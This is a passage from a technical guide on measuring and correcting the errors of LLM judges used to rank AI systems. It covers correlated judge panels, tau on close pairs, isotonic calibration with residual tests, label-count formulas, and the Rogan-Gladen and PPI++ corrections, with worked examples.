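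Han and Kim looked for shared errors in the 2,351 comparisons on which all three cheaper judges picked a winner. All three disagreed with the voter on 15.8 percent of these comparisons, whereas independent disagreements would have coincided on 3.5 percent. However, each comparison has only one vote. If 15 percent of voters picked an answer that almost everyone else would reject, three perfect judges would all disagree with those voters. Individual quirks average out when votes are combined for each pair of systems, and the three judges shared a wrong conclusion on only one of the 23 pairs. Voters' quirks therefore probably explain much of the overlap.

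The same caution applies to a result from the Arena team, which had twelve models judge 1,460 English comparisons from 2026. Han and Kim report that when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6 percent of the time. A unanimous panel is therefore a poor predictor of what one user will prefer. It could still rank systems well if its disagreements with voters don't favour particular systems, but the analysis did not examine this.

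Larger panels help less than their size suggests. The majority vote of Han and Kim's five judges had a tau of 0.78, better than three of its members but worse than Haiku or Flash-Lite alone. Kohli (2026), whose work they cite, found strongly correlated errors among panel members deciding whether one statement follows from another, and titled the paper *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. If n judges have equally noisy errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces noise as much as averaging

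n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges would. Nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation no panel, however large, is worth more than 2.3.

Judges can also agree on a wrong order without favouring any system, as would happen if both had the stretched scale described earlier. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that knowing a judge behaves the same way towards every system is enough to determine the ranking when there are two possible scores, but not when there are three or more. For example, suppose bad, fair and good answers are worth 0, 1 and 2. System A's answers are all fair, so it averages 1. System B's are 40 percent good and 60 percent bad, so it averages 0.8. A judge that grades half of all fair answers as bad, and makes no other errors, gives A an average of 0.5 and B an average of 0.8. A second judge that made the same errors would also rank B first.

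Agreement between judges is least informative when developers have built judges into the systems being evaluated. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that using several judges, or judges from different model families, addresses only specific kinds of failure. In its hypothetical example, the relevant documents are defined as the top 20 results from BM25, a keyword-matching method, so BM25 gets a perfect score without being a perfect search engine. Similarly, if system B uses one judge to pick its answers, any second judge with similar preferences will also favour B.

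### Whose ranking to use as the reference

A low tau can also mean that the people who produced the reference ranking used different criteria from the judge. In Han and Kim's study, Opus and Sonnet agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku did. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that larger models give more weight to correctness, while casual voters give more weight to presentation. If so, Haiku's higher tau is not a reason for a team whose true outcome is correctness to prefer it.

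The choice of people can matter even more, as in Narayanan's comparison of SummEval's experts and crowdworkers. Across the four qualities rated (coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance), the judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Narayanan tried six sizes of one model family as the judge. From the smallest to the largest, the average correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with crowdworkers never exceeded 0.053. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did.

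Checking that raters agree with one another would not have revealed the problem, because both panels were internally consistent. Narayanan proposes checking how much of the variation in the labels depends on which system wrote the output:

η² = Σₖ nₖ(Ȳₖ − Ȳ)² / Σᵢ(Yᵢ − Ȳ)²

Here Ȳₖ is the average label over the nₖ outputs of system k, and Ȳ is the average over all outputs. With 1,600 summaries from 16 systems, chance alone produces a value of about 15/1,599, or 0.009. The experts' ratings gave values of 0.18 to 0.34, while the crowdworkers' gave 0.006 to 0.012. A low value can also mean that the systems are equally good, but the experts could tell these systems apart.

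This doesn't prove the experts right, because the rating procedure may explain part of the difference. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, whereas the crowdworkers rated once and alone. Narayanan also recounts a similar result from 2021, when Freitag and colleagues found that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked machine translation systems substantially differently. Such splits are hard to detect because few datasets keep ratings from separate panels. Of the 13 datasets Narayanan examined, only SummEval allows an output-by-output comparison of two panels.

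### A high tau and two close systems

Even against the right panel, a high tau can come entirely from easy pairs. Suppose a benchmark contains m products, each in an old and a new version, and the two versions of a product are always neighbours in the true ranking. The judge orders the products perfectly but puts the worse version of each one first. It gets m of the m(2m − 1) pairs wrong, so

τ = 1 − 2/(2m − 1)

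Tau is 0.78 with five products and 0.95 with 20. A developer who used this judge to choose between an old and a new version would always pick the worse one.

In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) measured how much easy pairs contribute to tau on popular automatic benchmarks. They computed each benchmark's tau with Chatbot Arena's ranking over all pairs of systems, then over only the pairs whose benchmark scores differed by no more than the improvement that recent papers typically report (0.5 points for MT-Bench and 2 points for the others).

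| Benchmark | Tau, all pairs | Tau, close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| MixEval | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| AlpacaEval 1.0 | 0.58 | −0.14 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.20 means 60 percent of pairs are in the same order as in the human ranking. For the length-corrected AlpacaEval, tau was 0.52 over pairs up to 5 points apart and 0.73 over pairs up to 10 points apart.

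These figures probably make the benchmarks look somewhat worse than they are, because Xu and colleagues kept pairs that people cannot separate either. Even a perfect judge would often disagree with the leaderboard on those pairs. Gao and colleagues filter out such pairs, but they define close pairs by human ratings, whereas Xu and colleagues use the gap in benchmark scores, which is the only gap a developer can see when deciding whether to trust a small lead.

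### What to report

A more useful figure than tau is *sign agreement*, the share of pairs for which the judge and the people put the same system first, grouped by the size of the judge's lead. An invented report on 16 systems, all of which people can tell apart, might look like this:

| Judge's lead | Pairs | Same order as people | Sign agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 24 | 14 | 58% | 39–76% |
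| 2 to 5 points | 30 | 25 | 83% | 66–93% |
| Over 5 points | 66 | 65 | 98% | 92–100% |

Tau over all 120 pairs is 0.73, but the first row is more relevant to a team whose new prompt leads by 1.5 points. In that row, the judge may be no better than chance.

The intervals in the table are too narrow, because they treat the pairs as independent although each system appears in 15 of them. Resampling the prompts shows how much the result depends on the choice of prompts. To judge how well the result would carry over to a new system, the team has to resample the systems too. Han and Kim's study has only 23 pairs. Even if those were independent, Haiku's 22 matches would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 79 to 99 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that a judge orders at least 90 percent of close pairs correctly, a team needs 29 independent close pairs with no errors, since 0.9²⁹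 is just under 0.05. If no system may appear twice, that takes 58 systems.

The report should also describe the human panel, including who the raters were, what instructions they followed, how many of them rated each output, and whether they saw one another's ratings. It should state whether the raters and the judge assessed the same outputs, how many pairs the team dropped because people could not rank one output above the other, and how much of the variance in the labels is explained by which system produced the output (η²).

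## Checking and correcting numeric judge scores with a small set of labels

A few hundred labels can both test and correct a judge's numeric scores. But if the judge favours one system over another, the labels fix the ranking only if the correction is different for each system. Landesberg and Narayan describe a full procedure for a common case, where a team can run every system on the same prompts and have the judge score every answer.

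### From judge score to predicted label

The team picks one system, usually the one already in use, and labels a random 5 to 25 percent of its outputs. It then fits a curve that predicts the label from the judge score. Landesberg and Narayan use *isotonic regression*, which finds the curve with the smallest squared error among those that never fall as the score rises.

Suppose four outputs have scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90 and labels of 0.40, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.80. The label drops from 0.60 to 0.50 as the score rises from 70 to 80, so isotonic regression gives both scores the average of their labels, 0.55. The predictions are then 0.40, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.80. With more data, the method keeps merging neighbours until the predictions never decrease as the score rises. Merging doesn't change the total, so the average prediction for the labelled outputs equals their average label.

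A curve based on the score alone makes the same prediction for two answers with the same score, even if one is three times as long. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend a two-stage version. The first stage predicts the label from both score and length, using a flexible formula that can fall as well as rise. If the judge overrates long answers, this stage predicts a lower label for a long answer with a score of 80 than for a short one with the same score. The second stage ranks the outputs by these predictions and fits a rising curve from rank to label.

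The team then applies the curve to every output of every system. To check whether the curve suits a system that supplied no labels, the team labels a random sample of that system's outputs and computes each residual, the label minus the prediction. A one-sample t-test can check whether the residuals average zero, as they should if the predictions are right on average. Landesberg and Narayan advise 50 to 200 labels per system for the test.

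The same residuals can correct a system's estimated average:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ f(Sᵢ) + (1/m) Σ [Yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(Sᵢ)]

The first sum runs over all n outputs of the system and the second over the m labelled ones. The curve f₋ᵢ is fitted without output i, because a curve matches the labels it was trained on too closely. If the average prediction is 0.74 and the average residual on the labelled outputs is −0.03, the corrected estimate is 0.71.

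To compute a confidence interval, the team resamples the prompts with replacement 2,000 times and refits the curve each time. In Landesberg and Narayan's tests, 95 percent intervals contained the true value 93 to 99 percent of the time when they refitted the curve, but only 15 to 52 percent of the time when they treated it as exact.

### The benchmark, and what it says about ranking

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and the five systems described earlier (four Llama systems, two of them identical, and a deliberately unhelpful one). GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and GPT-5 scores were the labels. They repeated the comparison with different sample sizes and different shares of labelled outputs.

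| | Raw scores | Calibrated on score | Calibrated on score and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems ordered correctly | 90.9% | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| Best system identified | 79.6% | 84.1% | 89.5% |
| Typical error in a system's average | 0.083 | 0.022 | 0.026 |
| 95% intervals containing the true average | 0% | about 95% | about 95% |

The raw scores mostly ranked the systems correctly. Calibrating on the score alone improved the ordering by less than a percentage point, and most of the gain came from adding response length to the calibration. Five systems make ten pairs, and the unhelpful system is in four of them. If every method ordered those four correctly, raw scores ordered about 85 percent of the other six correctly and length-adjusted calibration about 91 percent. One of the six pairs a system with its own copy, so there is no real difference between them.

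The 0 percent in the last row reflects the level of the scores, not their order. GPT-4.1-nano's averages were typically 0.083 away from GPT-5's, while the raw intervals extended only about 0.008 to either side.

The copy, the system with the changed prompt and the larger model passed the residual test. The unhelpful system failed, with a mean residual of −0.31, but still ranked last. Landesberg and Narayan give its corrected value as about 0.48, against roughly 0.75 for the others. That can't be right, because its uncorrected prediction would then have been 0.79, ranking it first. The 0.48 is probably the value before correction, which would make the true average about 0.17.

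All of these figures measure agreement with GPT-5, which graded with the same instructions as the judge. If GPT-5 rates long answers more highly than users do, the length adjustment reproduces that bias and the ordering accuracy still goes up.

A smaller experiment on programming problems had better labels, since unit tests checked whether each answer was correct. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and Landesberg and Narayan fitted the curve on answers from GPT-4o, which passed the tests 87.4 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini's own answers passed 80.9 percent of the time and had a mean residual of −0.065, so the calibrated scores predicted a pass rate of about 87.4 percent for GPT-4o-mini too. The judge's bias towards its own answers hid the true gap of 6.5 points even after calibration on GPT-4o's labels, and a slightly larger bias would have ranked GPT-4o-mini above GPT-4o.

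### Why one rising curve cannot repair a shift

This failure is not specific to the curve that Landesberg and Narayan fitted. Suppose systems A and B have n outputs each. Sort each system's scores from highest to lowest, and call them a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, …. If the judge has shifted B's scores above A's throughout, then bᵢ ≥ aᵢ for every i. A curve f that never falls preserves each of these inequalities:

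f(bᵢ) ≥ f(aᵢ) for every i

Averaging over i gives

f̄_B ≥ f̄_A

In the six-row table, B's sorted scores are 92, 73 and 44, and A's are 90, 70 and 40. B, the worse system, has the higher score at every rank, so a shared rising curve can't put A ahead, whatever the labels are and however many there are. At best, the curve is flat and the two systems tie. The same holds in the long run for the example with a correlation of 0.87.

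The proof does not depend on which system supplied the labels. A team that labels outputs from both systems but fits a single curve to the pooled labels still can't reverse the order. To reverse it, the team has to fit a separate curve for each system or add each system's own average residual to its estimate. Adding one system's average residual to both estimates doesn't change their order.

A shared curve can change the order only when the sorted scores cross, as they did for the judge with the stretched scale.

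The alternative is to add a variable to the curve that captures the bias, such as answer length. Suppose the judge in the six-row table adds 3 points for every extra 100 words, and B's answers are 250 words longer than A's. The judge then overscores B by 7.5 points relative to A. Subtracting those points lowers B's average from 69.7 to 62.2, below A's 66.7. This works only if length accounts for the bias and the labelled answers cover the relevant lengths. If A's answers all have fewer than 300 words and B's all have more than 500, labels on A's answers can't be used to estimate how much the judge overrates B's.

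A system's scores can also fall where there are few labels to fit the curve. In the programming experiment, this happened to 31 percent of the scores for a deliberately buggy system, which were below the tenth percentile of GPT-4o's scores. An isotonic curve stays flat outside the range of labelled scores. Landesberg and Narayan suggest withholding estimates of a system's average if more than 5 percent of its scores lie outside that range and the curve is flat at the edge.

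Some methods try to estimate a judge's bias from its verdicts alone. But if longer answers win more often, you can't tell from the verdicts whether the judge favours length or longer answers are better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that these methods cannot identify this kind of bias, so the correction comes from what the method's builder assumed beforehand. Position bias is the exception, because a team can swap the two answers and see whether the verdict changes.

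A team also cannot safely reuse a correction made for someone else's judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that bias towards verbose answers varies between model families, and warns that an adjustment calibrated for one provider may not work for another.

### The difference between two residuals

Write r̄ for a system's average residual. The true gap between two systems is then

Ȳ_A − Ȳ_B = (f̄_A − f̄_B) + (r̄_A − r̄_B)

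The ranking therefore depends on the difference between the two residuals, but the procedure tests each system separately. If both systems have an average residual of −0.10, both fail the test even though their order is correct.

A system can also fail the check because it is truly better or worse than the system that supplied the labels. Suppose a judge is unbiased and its errors have the same variance as true quality. The best prediction of quality is then only half as far from the average as the judge's score is. If B is truly 0.10 worse than A, a curve fitted to A's labels predicts that B is 0.05 worse, so B's average residual is −0.05. Correcting for that residual widens the predicted gap without changing the order. The unhelpful system in the benchmark probably failed partly for this reason, since its predicted score was low and its residual was large and negative.

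Landesberg and Narayan measured this effect on 9,999 pairwise comparisons from Chatbot Arena, in which the first answer won about half the time. When they fitted the curve on a sample in which the first answer won only 30 percent of the time, the estimates were 0.14 too low.

The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose the curve puts B ahead of A by 0.04, but A's average residual is 0.03 and B's is −0.03. With 100 labels per system and a residual standard deviation of 0.2, each average has a standard error of 0.02. Both averages are 1.5 standard errors from zero, so both systems pass their separate tests. But the averages differ by 0.06, with a standard error of 0.028, which is statistically significant. After correcting for the residuals, the best estimate puts A ahead by 0.02, whereas a team that relied on the separate tests would choose B.

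### How many labels the test needs

To detect a difference δ between two average residuals with 80 percent power, at the usual 5 percent significance level, a team needs

m = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

labels per system, where σ is the standard deviation of the residuals. With σ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, that comes to about 250. The value of 0.2 is realistic for graded labels: in the sample that Sood examined, a label standard deviation of 0.227 and a correlation of 0.39 imply a residual standard deviation of 0.21.

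| Labels per system | Smallest difference detected with 80% power | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.078 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.055 |
| 200 | 0.056 | 0.039 |
| 250 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.018 |

Landesberg and Narayan's 50 to 200 labels are plenty for catching a failure as large as the unhelpful system's, since even with 50 labels a residual of −0.31 would be about 11 standard errors from zero. But that is too few labels to choose between close competitors. With 100 labels per system, the interval extends 0.055 to either side of the estimated difference, so even an observed difference of zero would not rule out a true difference of 0.05. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that two similar systems are in the right order.

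Pass-or-fail labels often have residuals with a standard deviation near 0.4, which quadruples the requirement to about 1,000 labels per system. Comparing many systems also raises the requirement, because the 5 percent significance level must be divided among all the pairs. Five systems make ten pairs, which raises the requirement from 250 labels per system to about 430.

Labelling both systems' answers to the same prompts usually reduces the number of labels needed, because a difficult or ambiguous prompt tends to push both residuals in the same direction. If the two residuals on a prompt correlate at 0.5, the variance of their difference halves, and 125 shared prompts give the same precision as 250 separate labels per system.

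Collecting more judge scores is a poor substitute for collecting more labels. In the main benchmark, with 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, uncertainty about the curve accounted for roughly 90 percent of the estimate's variance. A label in the benchmark cost about 16 times as much as a judge score, and at that ratio Landesberg and Narayan calculate that labelling 17 percent of the outputs would have used the budget most efficiently.

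### When the judge saves any labels at all

A team with labels on both systems could compare the average labels and ignore the judge. Including the judge's scores makes the comparison more precise, but sometimes only slightly.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, derives how many human ratings a team needs once it also has judge scores. If n* ratings would be enough without a judge, then even an unlimited number of judge scores cannot reduce the requirement below

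n* × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human ratings and the values predicted from the judge. With ρ² = 0.70, 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge scores are as precise as 200 human ratings. The lower limit is 60. At ρ² = 0.10, doubling the judge scores from 200 to 400 reduces a requirement of 95 ratings only to 92.

When two systems answer the same prompts, the relevant ρ is the correlation between the difference in their scores and the difference in their labels. That is close to the within-prompt correlation, so the pooled correlation makes the judge look more useful than it is. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of labels that a corrected comparison is worth:

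effective labels = m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/n)]

Applied to the correlations that Landesberg measured, with 100 prompts labelled out of 2,000, it gives:

| Judge | Effective labels, using the pooled correlation | Effective labels, using the within-prompt correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 356 | 187 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 149 | 120 |
| The judge in Landesberg's main test | 127 | 107 |

In the last row, 2,000 judge scores for each system add as much information as seven extra labels. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge whose ρ² is below 0.2. Of these three judges, only GPT-5.2 reaches 0.4 within prompts, with a ρ² of 0.49.

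Arawjo's software package, evalstats, uses a version of the residual correction that adjusts to the quality of the judge:

θ̂ = λ × (average prediction over all outputs) + average of (Y − λ × prediction) over the labelled outputs

The software estimates the weight λ, which lies between 0 and 1, from the data. The result equals Landesberg and Narayan's corrected estimate when λ = 1 and the average label when λ = 0. With enough labels, it is therefore no less precise than the labels alone, but with few labels λ is uncertain. Arawjo aims for at least 30 labels per system and reports nothing below 15. Those minimums are meant to keep the intervals reliable, but small differences between systems can still go undetected. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, the smallest difference detectable with 30 labels per system is about 0.14.

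A simulated example shows how the correction can change a conclusion. A student tests whether style rules improve written feedback on 60 practice interviews, using a judge that rewards length. The rules make the feedback shorter, and the judge scores it 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so the rules seem to have no effect. The student then labels the feedback on 15 interviews, both with and without the rules. The judge's agreement with these labels looks excellent, at 0.83, but the corrected estimate is a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The true gain in the simulation was 1.5. Fifteen labeled interviews were enough because the residual differences varied by only about 1.6 points, or 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

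Judge scores need correction even when the judge agrees well with people. Arawjo simulated biased judges grading systems of equal quality and counted how often a standard test on the raw scores found a difference. For ratings on a five-point scale, false findings were most common when agreement between judge and people was 0.80 to 0.90, and the rate returned to the expected 5 percent only above 0.99. Scores that agree this well with people's ratings contain little noise, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant.

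All of these corrections require the team to choose the labelled outputs at random. If people label only the outputs that look suspicious, the average residual describes only those outputs. The team must also use labels that played no part in developing the judge. If the team rewrites the judge's instructions after reading the labelled outputs, the residuals on those outputs will be smaller than on the rest.

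A team can label more of the outputs that the judge predicts poorly, as long as it divides each residual by that output's chance of selection. This usually saves only a few labels. In one of Kim's examples, ρ² is 0.8 for half the outputs and 0.3 for the other half, and the best allocation needs 94 labels, compared with about 101 for a uniform sample.

### Calibration by group

Variables other than length can also capture a judge's bias. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies *multicalibration*, which requires residuals to average close to zero within many groups at once, and within each range of the judge's confidence. One group might contain all comparisons in which only the first answer comes from the judge's own model family. The method uses the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of the difference between the two answers to search for groups with large residuals, so it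 can correct some biases that nobody has named.

Across five datasets of 709 to about 74,000 labelled comparisons each, the method reduced the median calibration error by about 64 percent for groups defined by position, 60 percent for length and 46 percent for model family. The judge's accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Specifying the groups explicitly reduced the length error by about another third. The improvements were largest on the large datasets. On the smallest, specifying the position groups lowered the error only from 13.4 to 12.5 percent.

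A team that has kept thousands of labels from earlier comparisons can therefore include length, position and model family in the calibration, which should leave less bias for the labels on a new system to correct. But groups missing from the old labels may stay uncorrected, and a new system may have a style that none of the old ones had. The study also used pairwise verdicts rather than numeric scores, and it did not test whether the rankings of whole systems improved. For a team with only a few hundred labels, using each system's own average residual is simpler and corrects the quantity that determines the ranking.

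### Choosing what to report

For each pair of systems, the team adds the difference in average residuals to the predicted lead, then computes an interval for the result. The invented cases below assume 250 labels per system, residuals with a standard deviation of 0.2, and enough judge scores that their sampling error is negligible.

| Predicted lead of B | B's average residual minus A's | Corrected lead of B | 95% interval | Decision |
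|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.075 to 0.145 | Reuse the calibration |
| 0.04 | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.085 to −0.015 | Recalibrate and rank A first |
| 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.025 to 0.045 | Report no order |

- Reuse the shared calibration if no plausible difference in residuals could cancel the predicted lead. In the first case, the difference could be as low as −0.045, which is far too small to cancel a lead of 0.12. The team can then compare the same two systems on similar new prompts without buying more labels, as long as neither the systems nor the judge changes and the new lead is also well above 0.045.
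- Recalibrate if the difference in residuals is large enough to matter and the judge still predicts label differences reasonably well, with a ρ² above 0.2 and preferably above 0.4. Each system then gets its own average residual or its own curve. The team reports an order only if the interval for the corrected lead excludes zero.
- Rank on the labels alone if ρ² is below 0.2, or if the team has already labelled most of the prompts. This can be cheaper than it sounds when the difference is large. In Han and Kim's study, 100 human votes per pair were enough to order all 23 pairs with a clear human preference.
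- Report no order if the interval for the corrected lead includes zero and the team can't afford more labels. The same applies if one system has no labels and the team has no tested variable that captures the judge's bias.

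## Checking and correcting right-or-wrong verdicts

A judge that only accepts or rejects answers leaves a team no score to fit a curve to. How it treats a system comes down to its sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). If a share p of the system's answers is correct, the earlier formula for the pass rate simplifies to

p̃ = J · p + (1 − Sp)

where J is Youden's J, or Se + Sp − 1. Each extra point of true accuracy adds J points to the pass rate, and a system that gets everything wrong still passes 1 − Sp of the time.

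The main example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The judge passes 60 percent of answers from a system that is right half the time and 84 percent from one that is right 90 percent of the time, so a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 24. Its two kinds of error cancel at a true accuracy of 75 percent, and it overrates systems below that level and underrates those above it.

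### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for p gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

p̂ = (p̃ + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With a pass rate of 0.60, the judge above gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.50, which is the true accuracy.

In practice the team has to estimate the two error rates from labelled answers, and that adds uncertainty. With n verdicts, m₁ labelled answers that are correct and m₀ that are wrong, the standard error is

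√[p̃(1 − p̃)/n + (1 − p̂)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p̂² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J

With 1,000 verdicts and 100 labelled answers of each kind (right and wrong), the standard error of the corrected pass rate is 0.052, so its 95 percent interval runs from 0.40 to 0.60. The interval around the raw pass rate runs from 0.57 to 0.63 and does not contain the true value.

Yet 200 labels on a random sample of the system's own answers would have given an interval of only ±0.07, without any judge. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction works better than counting the correct answers in such a sample. For a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, J must be above 0.71, even with unlimited verdicts. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, the correction works better only for systems with a true accuracy between 17 and 83 percent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot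 Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

The Rogan-Gladen correction is therefore most attractive when the labels come from another system. It assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the labelled answers as on the new ones, but the two sets can differ in the share of answers that are correct. Suppose the labels come from an old system that is right 75 percent of the time, and the new system is right 50 percent of the time. The judge passes 75 percent of the old system's answers, so its average error there is zero, but it passes 60 percent of the new system's answers. Subtracting the old average error would leave the estimate at 60 percent, while the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct 50 percent.

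That assumption fails when the judge's bias differs between systems, and such bias causes most reversals. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that answer length, style or prompt type could violate the assumption.

A correction can also make a nearly correct ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six older chatbots by their win rates on Chatbot Arena, using 100 random splits with 10 percent of the comparisons labelled.

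| Judge | Splits with the exact human ranking, raw | Splits with the exact human ranking, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, 40% labelled | 61% | 75% |

Gemini 3 Flash's raw verdicts had a Kendall's tau of 0.867, which for six systems means one reversed pair out of 15 in every split. The correction often removed that error, but it added enough noise to create others, so tau rose only to 0.891. GPT-4.1 had little bias to remove, so with few labels the correction added more error than it removed.

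### Prediction-powered inference

The weighted correction described for numeric scores also works for verdicts. Statisticians call it PPI++, after prediction-powered inference (PPI), the unweighted version. It starts from the labels and uses the verdicts to adjust for the luck of the sample:

p̂ = Ȳ + λ (p̃_unlabelled − p̃_labelled)

Ȳ is the share of labelled answers that are correct, and the bracket is the difference in pass rate between the unlabelled and labelled answers. The best weight λ is the share of all answers that are unlabelled, multiplied by the difference between the share of accepted answers that are correct and the share of rejected answers that are correct.

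For example, a team labels 100 of a system's 1,000 answers and finds 48 correct. The judge accepts 57 of the 100, of which 43 are correct, and rejects 43, of which 5 are correct. It accepts 60 percent of the other 900. Then λ is 0.9 × (43/57 − 5/43), or 0.57, and the estimate is 0.48 + 0.57 × (0.60 − 0.57), or about 0.50. The judge accepted a slightly smaller share of the labelled answers than of the rest, so the labelled sample was probably a little worse than average, and the formula raises the estimate.

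PPI++ assumes only that the labelled answers are a random sample of the same system's answers. The judge may have any error rates, and these may differ between systems, but every new system needs its own labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for right-or-wrong verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be in large samples. They also prove that Rogan-Gladen is less precise than even plain PPI unless the judge is perfect. In the example, with a true accuracy of 0.50 and the judge error rates given earlier, the standard error is 0.050 for the labels alone, 0.041 for PPI++ and about 0.070 for Rogan-Gladen. In a simulation with sensitivity and specificity at 0.6, Rogan-Gladen's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++'s.

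Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, with 41 to 49 labels per pair. The 90 percent intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen. Claude's true win rates were 0.523, 0.496 and 0.451, so even an interval of 0.27 is far too wide to show which model people preferred. The judges' raw verdicts favored one model more clearly, but it could be the wrong one. People slightly preferred Qwen3-235B to Claude, but the error rates that Chen and colleagues estimate imply that GPT-4o-mini's raw verdicts gave Claude a win rate of around 62 percent and GPT-5.2's around 56 percent.

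### A measured reversal in biology

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the effect of correcting a judge's verdicts on two systems with labels from only one of them. The two systems, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Fiedler removed the final answer letter from each response and asked two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The labels came from the answer key. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

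On the biology test questions, Gemma 3 was right 76.6 percent of the time and Qwen 71.8 percent, a lead of 4.8 points for Gemma 3. The estimates of that lead, in points with 95 percent intervals, were as follows:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
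| Rogan-Gladen, each system's own labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, same number of labels in total | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | 13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |

Both judges ranked the worse system first, with intervals that exclude zero. The shared correction simulates a case where a company has labels for its current model but none for the challenger. It made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4. Self-preference can't explain the result, because Gemma 4 marked down a model from its own family.

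The error rates on the calibration questions show where the reversal came from:

| Subject and judge | System | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | Gemma 3 | 0.746 | 0.348 | 0.09 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | Qwen 2.5 | 0.988 | 0.395 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 | 0.746 | 0.435 | 0.18 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 | 0.975 | 0.553 | 0.53 |
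| Mathematics, Mistral Large | Gemma 3 | 0.887 | 0.509 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | Qwen 2.5 | 0.947 | 0.569 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 | 0.878 | 0.764 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 | 0.919 | 0.752 | 0.67 |

In biology, the judges accepted nearly all of Qwen's correct answers but rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's. These rejections alone lower Gemma 3's pass rate by about 18 points. The rates imply that each judge rejected 49 of Gemma 3's 193 correct calibration answers. The matching counts suggest that something in the answers caused the rejections, such as too little reasoning left to grade after the answer letter was removed. Some of the rejections may have been fair, because the judges were told to require accurate and sufficient reasoning, while the answer key covers only the letter.

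PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead of Qwen but overstated the lead, and three of its four intervals exclude the true value. Most of the overstatement seems to come from the random split, although Fiedler attributes it to the poor quality of the judges. The published error rates imply that Gemma 3 answered 193 of the 239 calibration questions correctly and Qwen 163, so the labels alone give Gemma 3 a lead of 12.6 percentage points. The judges' verdicts on Gemma 3 were so uninformative that PPI++ gave them almost no weight, so they could hardly correct for an unrepresentative sample.

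### Why a small J magnifies the error

If a team uses the same error rates for both systems, the terms in Sp cancel and the corrected gap is

p̂_A − p̂_B = (p̃_A − p̃_B) / J

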